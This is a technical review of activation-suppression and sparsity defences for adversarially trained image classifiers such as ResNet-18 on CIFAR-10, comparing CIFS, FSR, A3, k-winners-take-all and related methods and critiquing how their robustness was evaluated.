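CIFS does not combine well with every form of adversarial training. Besides AT, Yan and colleagues tried TRADES and friendly adversarial training (FAT), which starts with weak adversarial examples and makes them stronger as training proceeds. The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 are:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.56 | 55.11 | 46.62 | 44.72 |
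| AT + CIFS | 83.86 | 58.86 | 51.23 | 48.74 |
| FAT | 87.16 | 56.43 | 47.64 | 45.35 |
| FAT + CIFS | 86.35 | 59.47 | 51.68 | 49.52 |
| TRADES | 83.96 | 57.09 | 50.27 | 48.83 |
| TRADES + CIFS | 85.20 | 54.76 | 46.13 | 43.65 |

CIFS raises accuracy under PGD-100 by about four points with AT and FAT but lowers it by 5.2 points with TRADES, leaving the network less robust than with plain AT. TRADES alone matches AT with CIFS almost exactly in both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-100, so switching from the AT loss to TRADES gives the same improvement as adding CIFS to AT.

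Yan and colleagues do not explain the failure. The true label may make the TRADES penalty on differences between clean and attacked predictions too easy to satisfy. If the module inserts the true label for both the clean and attacked images, their masks will agree more often in training than at test time, and the penalty will not reflect part of the damage an attack can do. Computing the penalty with masks built only from predicted classes would test this.

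The size of the drop may also depend on the implementation. In ResNet-18 experiments by Gonçalves and colleagues, adding CIFS to TRADES leaves accuracy under PGD-100 unchanged at about 50.5%, but lowers AutoAttack accuracy from 46.98% to 45.39% and clean accuracy from 84.02% to 81.34%.

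## Is it better to suppress, repair or scale down the suspect channels?

Scaling down the suspect channels has produced better published scores than suppressing or repairing them. But a network trained with the leading scaling method kept four-fifths of its gain under AutoAttack when its scaling module was switched off at test time. The module seems to help mainly by changing what the network learns during training, so the choice between the three operations may matter less than it appears.

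### The case for repair

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, object to methods such as CAS and CIFS that damp channels. They argue that disturbed activations still contain useful evidence about the true class, and that suppression discards it. They cite an earlier finding that networks can learn to classify from non-robust features. But that finding concerns patterns in the input images, and a pattern that helps on clean images may be useless once an attacker has altered it.

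The suspect channels may contain little worth repairing. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features, and suggests two causes: every feature that an attack flips raises the training loss, and these features also interfere with others. This explanation is a hypothesis about a simplified model. If it also holds for image classifiers, adversarial training has already discarded much of what Kim and colleagues want to recover.

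Their measurements support the objection better than the argument does. When they passed only the suspect activations to the later layers of a ResNet-18, the network still classified 33.11% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the worst of four attacks, compared with 10% for guessing.

### How Feature Separation and Recalibration works

The Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR) module follows the last block of ResNet-18. A small convolutional network, the Separation Net, gives every single value in the feature map $f$ a robustness score $r$. FSR therefore works on positions within channels, not on whole channels. It turns the scores into a mask using Gumbel softmax, a smooth approximation of a random yes-or-no choice. At test time Kim and colleagues set the two noise terms to the same constant. They cancel, and since $\log\sigma(r)-\log(1-\sigma(r)) = r$, the mask reduces to

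$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r/\tau}}.$$

With their temperature $\tau = 0.1$, this is the same curve as the sigmoid mask with α = 10 that Yan and colleagues tried in CIFS, but it is applied to a learned score instead of a gradient.

The mask splits the feature map into a trusted part $f^+ = m \otimes f$ and a distrusted part $f^- = (1-m)\otimes f$, where $\otimes$ multiplies value by value. An auxiliary classifier makes a prediction from each, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and the separation loss is

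$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = -\log p^+_{y} - \log p^-_{y'}.$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $y'$ is the wrong class with the highest score in the network's final output. If the image shows a cat and the highest-scoring wrong class is "dog", the loss trains the mask to put the evidence for "cat" in the trusted part and the evidence for "dog" in the other.

A further small network $R$, the Recalibration Net, then computes a correction from the distrusted part:

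$$\tilde f^- = f^- + (1-m)\otimes R(f^-).$$

The recalibration loss is the cross-entropy between the auxiliary classifier's prediction on $\tilde f^-$ and the true label. It has the same weight as the separation loss. FSR uses the label only in these losses, not to select the mask, so it avoids the mismatch between training and testing that affects CAS and CIFS.

The module passes on the sum of the trusted and the repaired parts. Since $f^+ + f^- = f$, this sum simplifies to

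$$\tilde f = f + (1-m)\otimes R(f^-),$$

so FSR removes nothing from the feature map. It adds a correction wherever it distrusts the original. As described, $R$ ends in a ReLU, so the correction is never negative. A value of 0.8 with a mask of 0.2 and a correction of 0.5 becomes 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2. "Repair" here means adding enough evidence for the true class to outweigh the harmful evidence, which stays in place.

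### How much repair adds to suppression

On CIFAR-10 with AT, FSR raises ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.22% to 52.47% under PGD-20 and from 44.11% to 46.41% under AutoAttack, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.6 points. It also adds 1.6 points under AutoAttack with TRADES and 2.3 with MART. In the same tests, CAS scores 44.23% under AutoAttack and CIFS 43.94%, both close to the 44.11% of plain AT.

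Kim and colleagues tested the module by changing which features a trained FSR network passed on and, separately, by removing one stage of the module. In the lowest-of-four column, an image counts only if the network withstands all four attacks (FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and CW).

| Accuracy (%) | Lowest of four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AT, no module | 45.51 | 44.11 |
| FSR | 48.34 | 46.41 |
| FSR, trusted part only | 47.89 | 45.82 |
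| FSR, repaired part only | 46.93 | 44.52 |
| FSR, distrusted part only | 33.11 | 28.39 |
| No recalibration stage | 47.32 | 44.96 |
| No separation stage | 47.60 | 45.47 |

Without the recalibration stage, FSR becomes a suppression method, and its AutoAttack gain shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.9. This is the best direct evidence that repair beats suppression. However, the recalibration stage also adds trainable layers, and Kim and colleagues don't report a control that has equally large layers but lacks the repair loss.

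The trusted part of the full FSR network scores 45.82%, higher than the network with no recalibration stage. Learning to repair therefore improved the features even when the later layers did not receive the repaired part. Including that part at test time adds only 0.6 points.

Choosing the right activations to repair also matters less than one would expect from the design. In their supplementary materials, Kim and colleagues replaced the learned mask with a random one and got 46.77% in the lowest-of-four test, 1.3 points above AT. Repairing every activation gives 47.60%, and using the learned mask adds another 0.7 points. They also tried training the distrusted part to predict all classes equally instead of the most likely wrong class. This version scores 47.90% under attack and 85.16% on clean images, compared with 48.34% and 81.46% for the chosen design. The chosen loss thus lowers clean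 accuracy by 3.7 points and raises robustness by less than half a point.

FSR's checks for gradient masking are incomplete. More PGD steps and larger perturbations lower accuracy, as expected. But FSR raises accuracy from 39.55% to 52.65% under the query-based NAttack, more than five times its gain under AutoAttack. CAS showed the same imbalance because it obstructed attackers who saw only the final output. The 39.55% baseline is also odd because it makes NAttack appear stronger than AutoAttack on plain AT, though NAttack was run on only 1,000 images.

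No test targeted the Separation Net. Kim and colleagues chose a soft mask partly to avoid gradient masking, and a binary mask did lower accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.26%. Yet the soft mask's slope with respect to the score falls from 2.5 at $r = 0$ to about 0.0005 at $r = 1$, so away from zero the gradient gives an attacker almost no information about how to change the mask.

### Scaling individual values

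*Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* raises a similar objection to suppressing whole channels, but keeps the design of CAS. Its auxiliary classifier has a separate weight for every position in every channel, so a layer of 512 four-by-four channels needs 81,920 weights for ten classes, compared with 5,120 in CAS.

The headline result is 82.35% accuracy under CW for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against 44.70% for plain AT. The clean accuracy is 84.73%, so CW hardly works at all. The attack gave the auxiliary loss the same small weight as training did, 0.01. An appendix reports what happens when the attacker raises it:

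| Weight of the auxiliary loss in the attack | PGD-20 (%) | CW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.33 | 84.60 |
| 0.01 | 64.84 | 82.35 |
| 0.1 | 56.22 | 60.91 |
| 1 | 46.99 | 46.95 |
| 10 | 46.66 | 46.79 |
| Plain AT | 44.33 | 44.70 |

The gain under CW falls from 37.7 points to 2.1. On a WideResNet, the PGD-20 gain almost disappears (47.19% against 47.06%). Accuracy levels off by a weight of 10, so an attack on the module alone would probably not lower it much further.

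The same flaw distorts the choice of suppression strength. Each network faced an attack that used its own training weight, β (λ in the paper), so a lower β also meant a weaker attack on the module. Under PGD-20, the network trained with β = 0.01 scored 64.84% and the one trained with β = 1 scored 47.45%. When the attack weight is 1 for both, the scores are 46.99% and 47.45%. The tuning had therefore picked the setting with the least effective attack. The abstract of the 2023 journal version still gives 82.35% as its headline figure.

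### How Activation Amplification and Attenuation works

Gonçalves and colleagues place their Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3) module after the last block, where it scales activations down by an amount that depends on the image. During training, the module also produces a deliberately worse version of the same activations, and the network learns from the contrast between the two versions.

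A3 computes a channel mask $m$ from the activations $z$, again with Gumbel softmax at a temperature of 0.1. The activation totals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine a first scaling factor:

$$f_m = \frac{\log(1+s_2)}{\log(1+s_1)}.$$

The second factor, $f_{1m}$, is one minus the first.

The module combines the mask and the factors into one scaling term and applies it in opposite directions:

$$z_{\text{att}} = z\,\big[1 - \mathrm{Scale}(z,m)\big], \qquad z_{\text{amp}} = z\,\big[1 + \mathrm{Scale}(z,m)\big].$$

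At test time the network uses only the attenuated output $z_{\text{att}}$.

In a hypothetical layer with two channels, for example, channel A supports "cat", channel B supports "dog", and the mask marks B as suspect. The term $s_1$ is the sum of both activations, and $s_2$ is the sum over the marked channels. The factor $f_m$ scales the marked channel, and $f_{1m}$ scales the other.

| Picture of a cat | Activations (A, B) | $f_m$ | Attenuated | Amplified |
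|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4, 2) | 0.56 | (2.26, 0.87) | (5.74, 3.13) |
| Attacked | (3, 4) | 0.77 | (2.32, 0.90) | (3.68, 7.10) |

The attack makes B stronger than A. But $f_m$ grows with B's share of the activity, so the module cuts B more sharply. The attenuated activations are almost the same as for the clean picture, with "cat" ahead. Amplification does the reverse and widens the lead of "dog".

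Two extra losses use this contrast. The ranking loss compares the cross-entropy of the two predictions,

$$\mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{att}}, y) - \mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{amp}}, y),$$

and pushes the attenuated error below the amplified one. It passes this difference through a hinge, which stops the loss from rewarding an ever larger gap. If the two activations in the example are also the logits, the attacked cat has a cross-entropy of 0.22 after attenuation and 3.45 after amplification, so the order is already right. The contrastive loss works on the logits and treats the amplified output as a negative example, one that the attenuated output should not resemble. In the default settings, the ranking loss has a weight of 1 and the contrastive loss a weight of 5.

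The hinge prevents training from settling on a trivial solution. When Gonçalves and colleagues replaced the ranking loss with a term that rewards only errors in the amplified output, the network's clean accuracy fell to 11.19%.

### Eighteen comparisons under one protocol

Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 and several earlier modules on all 18 combinations of three training methods (AT, TRADES and MART), two networks (ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). They ran the official code for each earlier module with its recommended settings.

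CAS and CIFS lower AutoAttack accuracy in all 18 settings, usually by half a point to two points, but they often raise PGD-20 accuracy. On WideResNet-34-10, CAS raises PGD-20 accuracy in seven of nine settings and CIFS in eight. For ResNet-18 with AT on CIFAR-10, CAS raises PGD-20 accuracy from 49.12% to 50.02% but lowers AutoAttack accuracy from 44.28% to 43.40%. CIFS raises PGD-20 accuracy to 51.30% and lowers AutoAttack accuracy to 43.65%.

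The results for WideResNet-34-10 with AT follow the same pattern:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, PGD-20 | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 51.58 | 48.18 | 22.84 | 18.79 |
| AT + CAS | 51.67 | 46.62 | 22.97 | 17.36 |
| AT + CIFS | 51.78 | 46.59 | 23.21 | 17.09 |
| AT + FSR | 53.81 | 48.80 | 23.40 | 19.28 |
| AT + FTA2C | 52.70 | 48.10 | 23.14 | 18.93 |
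| AT + A3 | 58.33 | 51.62 | 25.27 | 20.43 |

FTA2C is another feature-masking module from 2026. It adds 10.7 million parameters to ResNet-18, nearly doubling its size, whereas FSR adds 1.3 million and A3 0.3 million. Yet FTA2C raises AutoAttack accuracy in only 11 of the 18 settings.

FSR helps less here than in Kim and colleagues' own tests. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 points with TRADES and 0.3 with MART, compared with 1.6 and 2.3 in their tests. Across both networks and all three datasets, it helps in 9 of the 12 settings with these two training methods, always by less than a point.

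A3 raises AutoAttack accuracy in all 18 settings, by 0.9 to 4.3 points, but usually lowers clean accuracy slightly. On Tiny ImageNet with WideResNet-34-10, EMFF, a 2025 module that fuses several sets of features, has a higher AutoAttack score than A3, by 0.9 points with TRADES and 0.7 with MART. These two results contradict the claim by Gonçalves and colleagues that A3 scores highest with every training method.

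This comparison comes from the developers of A3, one of the methods compared. They tuned A3 on one of the 18 settings, ResNet-18 with AT on CIFAR-10, but left the other methods at their recommended values. The tables also appear to contain a copying error, because the WideResNet scores on CIFAR-10 for RiFT, a fine-tuning method, are identical with TRADES and with MART in every column.

None of this gives much reason to doubt the result for CAS and CIFS. The 18 settings are not independent, because they share baselines and test images, but a mistake in one or two would not reverse the pattern. The drop for CAS also matches the retest by Yan and colleagues. If the AutoAttack runs aimed only at the final output, an attack on the modules could lower both scores further. However, every group behind these retests has its own method to promote, and no group without one seems to have repeated the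 comparison.

### Where A3's gain comes from

A3 deserves the same scrutiny as CAS because its gain depends on the attack. For ResNet-18 with AT on CIFAR-10, A3 raises accuracy by 9.54 points under PGD-20, 4.14 under CW and 3.00 under AutoAttack. Accuracy drops by 4.8 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack with plain AT, and by 11.4 with A3. The difference between A3's gains is smaller with TRADES, at 3.5 points under PGD-20 and 2.3 under AutoAttack.

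The ablations show which parts of A3 produce the extra PGD accuracy. Each row below changes one thing:

| ResNet-18, AT, CIFAR-10 (%) | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full A3 | 58.66 | 47.28 |
| Module switched off at test time | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| $s_2/s_1$ in place of the logarithms | 51.95 | 46.85 |
| Binary mask | 52.23 | 46.83 |
| Ranking loss without the hinge | 52.05 | 46.84 |
| Module after block 1 instead of block 4 | 52.12 | 47.02 |
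| No ranking loss | 51.41 | 45.41 |
| No module | 49.12 | 44.28 |

Each of five quite different changes lowers accuracy by six to seven points under PGD-20 but by at most 0.6 under AutoAttack. The simplest explanation is that the full combination makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing many of them. Gonçalves and colleagues instead take the drops under PGD-20 as proof that the logarithm, the soft mask and the hinge are all important.

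The most informative of these tests switches the module off and passes the activations on unchanged. The trained network then keeps 2.44 of the 3.00 points it gained under AutoAttack. Even the amplified output, which the losses trained to be wrong, scores 45.92%, 1.6 points above plain AT. Most of the real gain therefore comes from training with A3, and a developer could remove the module afterwards and lose only 0.56 points under AutoAttack.

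The activation histograms fit this explanation. In a network trained with A3, unlike in the plain network, attacked images produce a separate group of low activations before the module scales anything.

The reason PGD is less effective against A3 is less clear. Unlike with CAS, the margin-based attack works better here, so cross-entropy seems to be the problem. A3 makes the network much less confident. Under PGD-100, its average confidence in wrong answers is 43.78%, compared with 63.77% for plain AT. When probabilities are spread over several classes, PGD may raise those of many wrong classes without pushing any past the true class, as in the earlier three-class example.

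### Is partial scaling better than hard masking?

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested suppression directly by multiplying the activations by the mask or by its complement, with no scaling factor:

| Output of the module | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuated | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |
| Unchanged | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Marked channels removed | 85.04 | 51.02 | 46.55 |
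| Only marked channels kept | 32.40 | 19.65 | 15.13 |

They conclude that suppression is worse than attenuation, in agreement with Kim and colleagues. But the hard masks appear to have been applied only at test time, to a network trained with attenuation. They describe no retraining, and the 32.40% clean accuracy would be surprising if the network had learned to work with only those channels. A fair test would train one network with hard masks and another with attenuation. Even in the existing comparison, removing the marked channels lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.7 points relative to attenuation.

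Removing the marked channels lowers clean accuracy by 0.07 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.17 points compared with leaving the output unchanged. The channels are therefore redundant, in that the network hardly needs them. But if attacks worked mainly through these channels, removing them should have raised robust accuracy, and it did not. In this network, at least, the mask does not identify the channels that attacks depend on.

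### The missing attack on the mask

Gonçalves and colleagues checked A3 for gradient masking with more PGD steps, larger perturbation limits and the separate components of AutoAttack. All the results go in the expected direction, and Square, the black-box component, is the weakest attack. However, none of these checks targets the mask, and increasing the perturbation limit did not reveal the weakness of CAS, which also lost accuracy steadily as the limit grew.

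In the two-channel example, such an attack could make the module mark A instead of B. The attacked activations (3, 4) would then become (1.00, 2.67), and the lead of "dog" would grow from 1 to 1.67, so the module would strengthen the attack. Ordinary gradients would rarely lead an attack to this point because the mask is nearly binary at a temperature of 0.1, but an explicit loss on the mask might.

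An easier test would be to compute adversarial examples on the network with its module switched off, where PGD-20 reduces accuracy to 51.56%, and then run them on the network with the module on. If accuracy fell well below 58.66%, the module would have been preventing PGD from finding adversarial examples. The same test would work for FSR if the attacker left out the correction when computing gradients.

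## What do direct sparsity terms on activations achieve?

A direct sparsity term penalizes a network for its active channels, without a module that decides which ones to damp. A moderate penalty has made ordinarily trained networks harder to fool on handwritten digits, but researchers seem not to have tested this direct penalty in adversarial training. The closest method tested there penalizes how far an attack shifts each feature, and it raises accuracy under PGD by one to two points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three other methods enforce sparsity with a fixed or random rule, and all three appeared robust until attackers corrected for their misleading gradients.

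### Penalties on weights and on activations

Much of the work on sparsity and robustness penalizes weights. For example, the training loss in *Robust Sparse Regularization* (2019) adds a multiple of the sum of all absolute weights to the combined losses on clean and attacked images. A zero weight removes one connection for every image, whereas a zero activation means only that one image lacks a pattern. Sparse weights don't guarantee sparse activations, because a filter with a single non-zero weight can still respond to every image. Activations can also be sparse when weights are not, since a filter full of non-zero weights can output zero for almost all images.

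To penalize activations in adversarial training, a developer would add a term to the loss on attacked images $x_i'$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big) + \gamma\,\Omega\big(z(x_i')\big)\Big].$$

Here $z$ contains the activations of a chosen layer and $\Omega$ measures how active they are. The weight γ is the suppression strength, with the same role as β in CAS. If $z_{kp}$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $p$, the usual choices for $\Omega$ are

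$$\ell_1:\ \sum_{k,p}|z_{kp}|, \qquad \ell_0:\ \text{the number of non-zero } z_{kp}, \qquad \text{group}:\ \sum_k \sqrt{\sum_p z_{kp}^2}.$$

Suppose a layer has three channels with four positions each: A = (4, 0, 0, 0), B = (1, 1, 1, 1) and C = (0.1, 0, 0, 0). Each penalty responds differently to the same changes:

| Change | ℓ1 | ℓ0 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 6 | 6.10 |
| Halve the 4 in A | 6.1 | 6 | 4.10 |
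| Remove C | 8.0 | 5 | 6.00 |
| Remove one value from B | 7.1 | 5 | 5.83 |
| Remove all of B | 4.1 | 2 | 4.10 |

The ℓ1 penalty falls by the amount of activity removed, wherever it was. The ℓ0 penalty doesn't change when the strongest value is halved, and it falls by the same amount whether the value removed is 0.1 or 1. The group penalty favours switching off whole channels. Removing B's four values one after another lowers it by 0.27, 0.32, 0.41 and finally 1.00, so the largest drop comes when the whole channel reaches zero.

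None of these penalties uses the label, so which activations survive depends on the classification loss. Under an ℓ1 penalty with γ = 0.01, an extra 0.1 of activation reduces the total loss only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.001. The penalty therefore spares activations that help classification enough, but it may suppress the wrong channels. A channel that lowers the true class's score on attacked images already raises the cross-entropy, so adversarial training favors suppressing it even without a penalty. The penalty mostly affects channels that make little difference either way, and removing such channels hardly affected the robustness of the network trained with A3.

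The ℓ1 and group penalties can also fall without the activations becoming sparser. With ReLU, a network can divide a layer's activations by ten and multiply the next layer's weights by ten without changing any output. The ℓ1 penalty in the example then drops from 8.1 to 0.81, although the same six values are active and the network is exactly as easy to attack. Weight decay limits this rescaling, but a low penalty is still poor evidence of sparsity. Rescaling does not change the ℓ0 penalty, but that penalty is a count with zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly.

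### An ℓ1 penalty in ordinary training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, added an ℓ1 penalty on activations to ordinary training. They trained two small networks, the fully connected LeNet-300-100 and the convolutional LeNet-5, on MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They measured accuracy under FGSM and the average distance DeepFool had to move an image to change its classification. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest such change. The first row for each network shows results without the penalty.

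| Network | Inactive units before the last layer (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM accuracy (%) | DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.25 | 98.20 | 28.62 | 1.32 |
| With penalty | 75.92 | 98.27 | 39.93 | 1.59 |
| With penalty, sparser | 95.22 | 97.96 | 20.98 | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51.26 | 99.11 | 73.88 | 2.78 |
| With penalty | 97.54 | 99.19 | 77.29 | 3.17 |
| With penalty, sparser | 99.64 | 99.10 | 67.41 | 2.08 |

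In both networks, some extra sparsity improves robustness, but too much makes the network less robust than it was originally. In this test, LeNet-5 is most robust with 97.5% of its units inactive, while LeNet-300-100 is already less robust than the original at 95%. Clean accuracy is almost the same in the sparsest LeNet-5 as in the original, so it does not reveal the loss of robustness.

This is weak evidence for using the penalty in adversarial training. FGSM and DeepFool are weak attacks by current standards, and an ordinarily trained network has many fragile features for the penalty to remove, most of which adversarial training would remove anyway. No published experiment, including any from 2025 or 2026, seems to add an ℓ1, ℓ0 or group penalty on activations to adversarial training and report the result under AutoAttack.

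The gap is odd because the experiment would be easy to run and unusually easy to interpret. An ℓ1 or group penalty is used only during training, so the finished network has no mask, auxiliary classifier or column of weights for an attacker to target. Standard attacks would therefore test it much more fairly than they test CAS. A useful experiment would train ResNet-18 with several values of γ, select checkpoints on held-out images, and report the number of active channels alongside AutoAttack accuracy to rule out the scaling loophole.

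### Penalizing the shift that an attack causes

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, penalize the change in each feature under attack. They call this change the feature's vulnerability. If $z_{lk}$ is feature $k$ in layer $l$ for the clean image and $\tilde z_{lk}$ the same feature for the attacked one, their Vulnerability Suppression loss adds the term

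$$\gamma \cdot \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-2}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l}\mathbb{E}\,\big|z_{lk}-\tilde z_{lk}\big|$$

to a classification loss on clean and attacked images. $L$ is the number of layers, $N_l$ is the number of features in layer $l$, and γ is the weight (λ in the paper).

Vulnerability Suppression penalizes how much an attack changes each feature, which fits the original diagnosis better than penalizing activity does. Suppose an attack moves one feature from 4.0 to 4.1 and another from 0 to 0.5. An ℓ1 penalty on the attacked image's features is 4.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so most of it falls on a strong, stable feature. Vulnerability Suppression adds 0.1 and 0.5, so most of its penalty falls on the feature that the attack switched on. It resembles the TRADES penalty, but compares inner features instead of output probabilities.

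Madaan and colleagues combine this loss with Adversarial Neural Pruning, which learns a keep-or-drop mask. The mask's loss has two parts, the classification loss on attacked images and a term that pulls the mask towards a prior favouring dropped features. The complete method sets about 77% of the units in VGG-16 to zero on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over five training runs, with PGD limited to 0.03, slightly below 8/255:

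| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | PGD-40 (%) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.76 | 13.79 | 0.077 |
| Ordinary training with pruning | 92.91 | 14.30 | 0.037 |
| Adversarial training (AT) | 87.50 | 49.85 | 0.050 |
| AT + Vulnerability Suppression | 87.44 | 51.52 | 0.024 |
| AT + Adversarial Neural Pruning | 88.36 | 55.63 | 0.022 |
| AT + both | 88.18 | 56.21 | 0.019 |

On its own, the Vulnerability Suppression loss halves the average shift and adds 1.7 points under PGD on CIFAR-10, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The gain is 2.3 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. Repeated runs, which are unusual in this field, make it possible to check whether these gains are due to chance. The CIFAR-10 gain is nearly four times its standard error, but the CIFAR-100 gain is less than twice its standard error and could be noise.

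The average shift is a poor guide to robustness, though. Pruning an ordinarily trained network brings its shift below that of plain AT, but its accuracy under PGD is still 35 points lower. Conversely, on MNIST, a network that began adversarial training from pretrained weights has three times the shift of an ordinary network (0.412 against 0.129), yet it classifies 88.26% of attacked images correctly, while the ordinary network gets none right. Even within adversarial training, Vulnerability Suppression and pruning reach almost the same shift, but pruning scores four points higher.

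Much of this follows from the definition. A dropped feature cannot shift, so pruning lowers the average automatically. Like the ℓ1 penalty, the measure can also be reduced just by rescaling, because dividing all activations by ten divides the shift by ten. It also ignores direction, so a shift that helps the true class counts as much as one that favours a rival. Madaan and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to the smaller shift, but their table doesn't support that.

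PGD may also overstate the accuracies in the table. An ordinarily trained network normally has close to 0% accuracy under an attack of this size, but this one still classifies 13.79% of images correctly under PGD-40 and 13.68% after 1,000 steps. When extra steps barely lower accuracy, the attack is probably stuck on images where the cross-entropy gradient is too small to follow. Madaan and colleagues plot a smooth loss surface as evidence against gradient masking, but a plot along two directions can easily miss it. A margin-based attack, or AutoAttack, would show how much of the 6.4-point gain from the full method is real.

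### k-winners-take-all

The older defences impose sparsity directly instead of using a penalty. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replace ReLU with the k-winners-take-all function, which keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer. They treat all the channels and positions of a layer as one list, so the function selects individual values rather than whole channels.

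The function was meant to make gradients useless to attackers, so that adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". For example, suppose a layer outputs (3.00, 2.01, 2.00), $k$ is 2, and the next layer multiplies these values by 1, 5 and −5. The function drops the third value, and the result is 3.00 + 10.05 = 13.05. The gradient with respect to the third value is zero, so a gradient-based attack doesn't change it. But raising it by only 0.02 makes the function drop the second value instead, and the result becomes 3.00 − 10.10 = −7.10.

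Xiao and colleagues prove that such jumps lie closer together in wider layers. They also show that jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image changes, so the network can still learn by gradient descent. Keeping fewer values makes the jumps larger and adversarial examples harder to find, so Xiao and colleagues preferred to keep a small fraction, in effect tuning the sparsity for stronger gradient masking.

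Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined the released version that keeps 10% of the values. Under a 400-step PGD attack, the loss jumped around and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. As they moved an image in a random direction, the margin stayed flat for a short distance and then jumped, even though the total change was at most 0.1%.

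They solved this by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, typically 8/255 away in each pixel value, and repeating this for 100 steps. That takes two million gradient computations per image, but averaging recovers the slope that the jumps had obscured. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, for which Xiao and colleagues had reported about 50%.

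Bai and colleagues cut accuracy to 16.72% with a similar averaged attack, but they ran it on their own version of the defence, which keeps 20% of the values. The two tests used different networks, so they don't show which attack is stronger. In both, the defence's accuracy falls far below the 40% to 50% that plain adversarial training usually achieves.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why a method that merely hid gradients reduced the robustness of adversarial training. Adversarial training relies on PGD to find harmful images, so if the defence blocks PGD during training, the network never learns from the images that would help it most. The same can happen with any suppression module that is in place while PGD generates the training images. CAS, for instance, obstructs attacks on the final output, but its training attack includes an auxiliary loss that gets around this. If Bai and colleagues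 had left that loss out, the damage might have been much greater.

### Stochastic Activation Pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) drop activations at random in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. They reasoned that a defender should play a mixed strategy against an attacker, as in many games. The method works on any existing network without retraining.

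For each layer, it draws activations with replacement, with a probability proportional to their size, and zeroes those it never draws. It then divides each survivor by its chance of surviving. With three activations and three draws, the numbers are:

| Activation | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Average over many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 6.41 | 6 |
| 3 | 66% | 4.57 | 3 |
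| 1 | 27% | 3.69 | 1 |

The weakest activation usually disappears on any one pass, but the division restores its average exactly. Over many passes, the layer therefore suppresses nothing and only adds noise to the original network. A simple attack computes its gradient from one random selection of activations, takes a step, and then faces a different selection. Averaging the gradient over many selections (EOT) removes most of the noise. In the test by Bai and colleagues, this lowered accuracy from 46.35% under PGD-20 to 19.98%.

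This method works by introducing randomness. Bai and colleagues say the same of k-winners-take-all, but that function always gives the same output for the same image. Averaging helps against it by smoothing over the jumps between neighbouring images.

A 2018 study of obfuscated gradients found that Stochastic Activation Pruning added no robustness, but it tested an incorrect reimplementation by Nicholas Carlini. The original method averages the network's output over many passes, while the reimplementation used only one. To keep clean accuracy near 83%, the reimplementation had to draw twice as many activations per layer, which weakened the defence. Dhillon and Carlini corrected the mistake in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). Against the correct version, the 2018 attack failed on most images even after more than 10,000 steps.

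Adversarial examples made on the same network without pruning did better, reaching the intended wrong class in 70% of cases. That result gave Dhillon and Carlini the idea for a BPDA attack, in which they kept the pruning when computing the network's output but left it out when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.1%. The defence was therefore ineffective, although the first published proof of this was wrong.

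### How MeanSparse derives its cutoff

MeanSparse, published in 2024, uses an ℓ0 penalty and gets around its missing slope. It counts how many activations differ from their average over the training images, so the penalty on a vector of activations $a$ with mean $\mu$ is $\gamma\|a-\mu\|_0$. Because gradient descent cannot reduce a count, the derivation introduces a copy $u$ of the activations. The copy bears the penalty, and a second term keeps it close to the original:

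$$\min_u\ \gamma\,\|u-\mu\|_0 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|a-u\|_2^2.$$

A larger λ lets the copy stray further. The problem splits into separate choices for each value, and only two options are worth considering. Keeping the value ($u = a$) costs γ. Replacing it with the mean ($u = \mu$) costs $(a-\mu)^2/2\lambda$. Anything in between incurs the full γ plus a further cost for the distance. Replacement is therefore cheaper whenever

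$$\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\lambda} < \gamma, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad |a-\mu| < \sqrt{2\gamma\lambda}.$$

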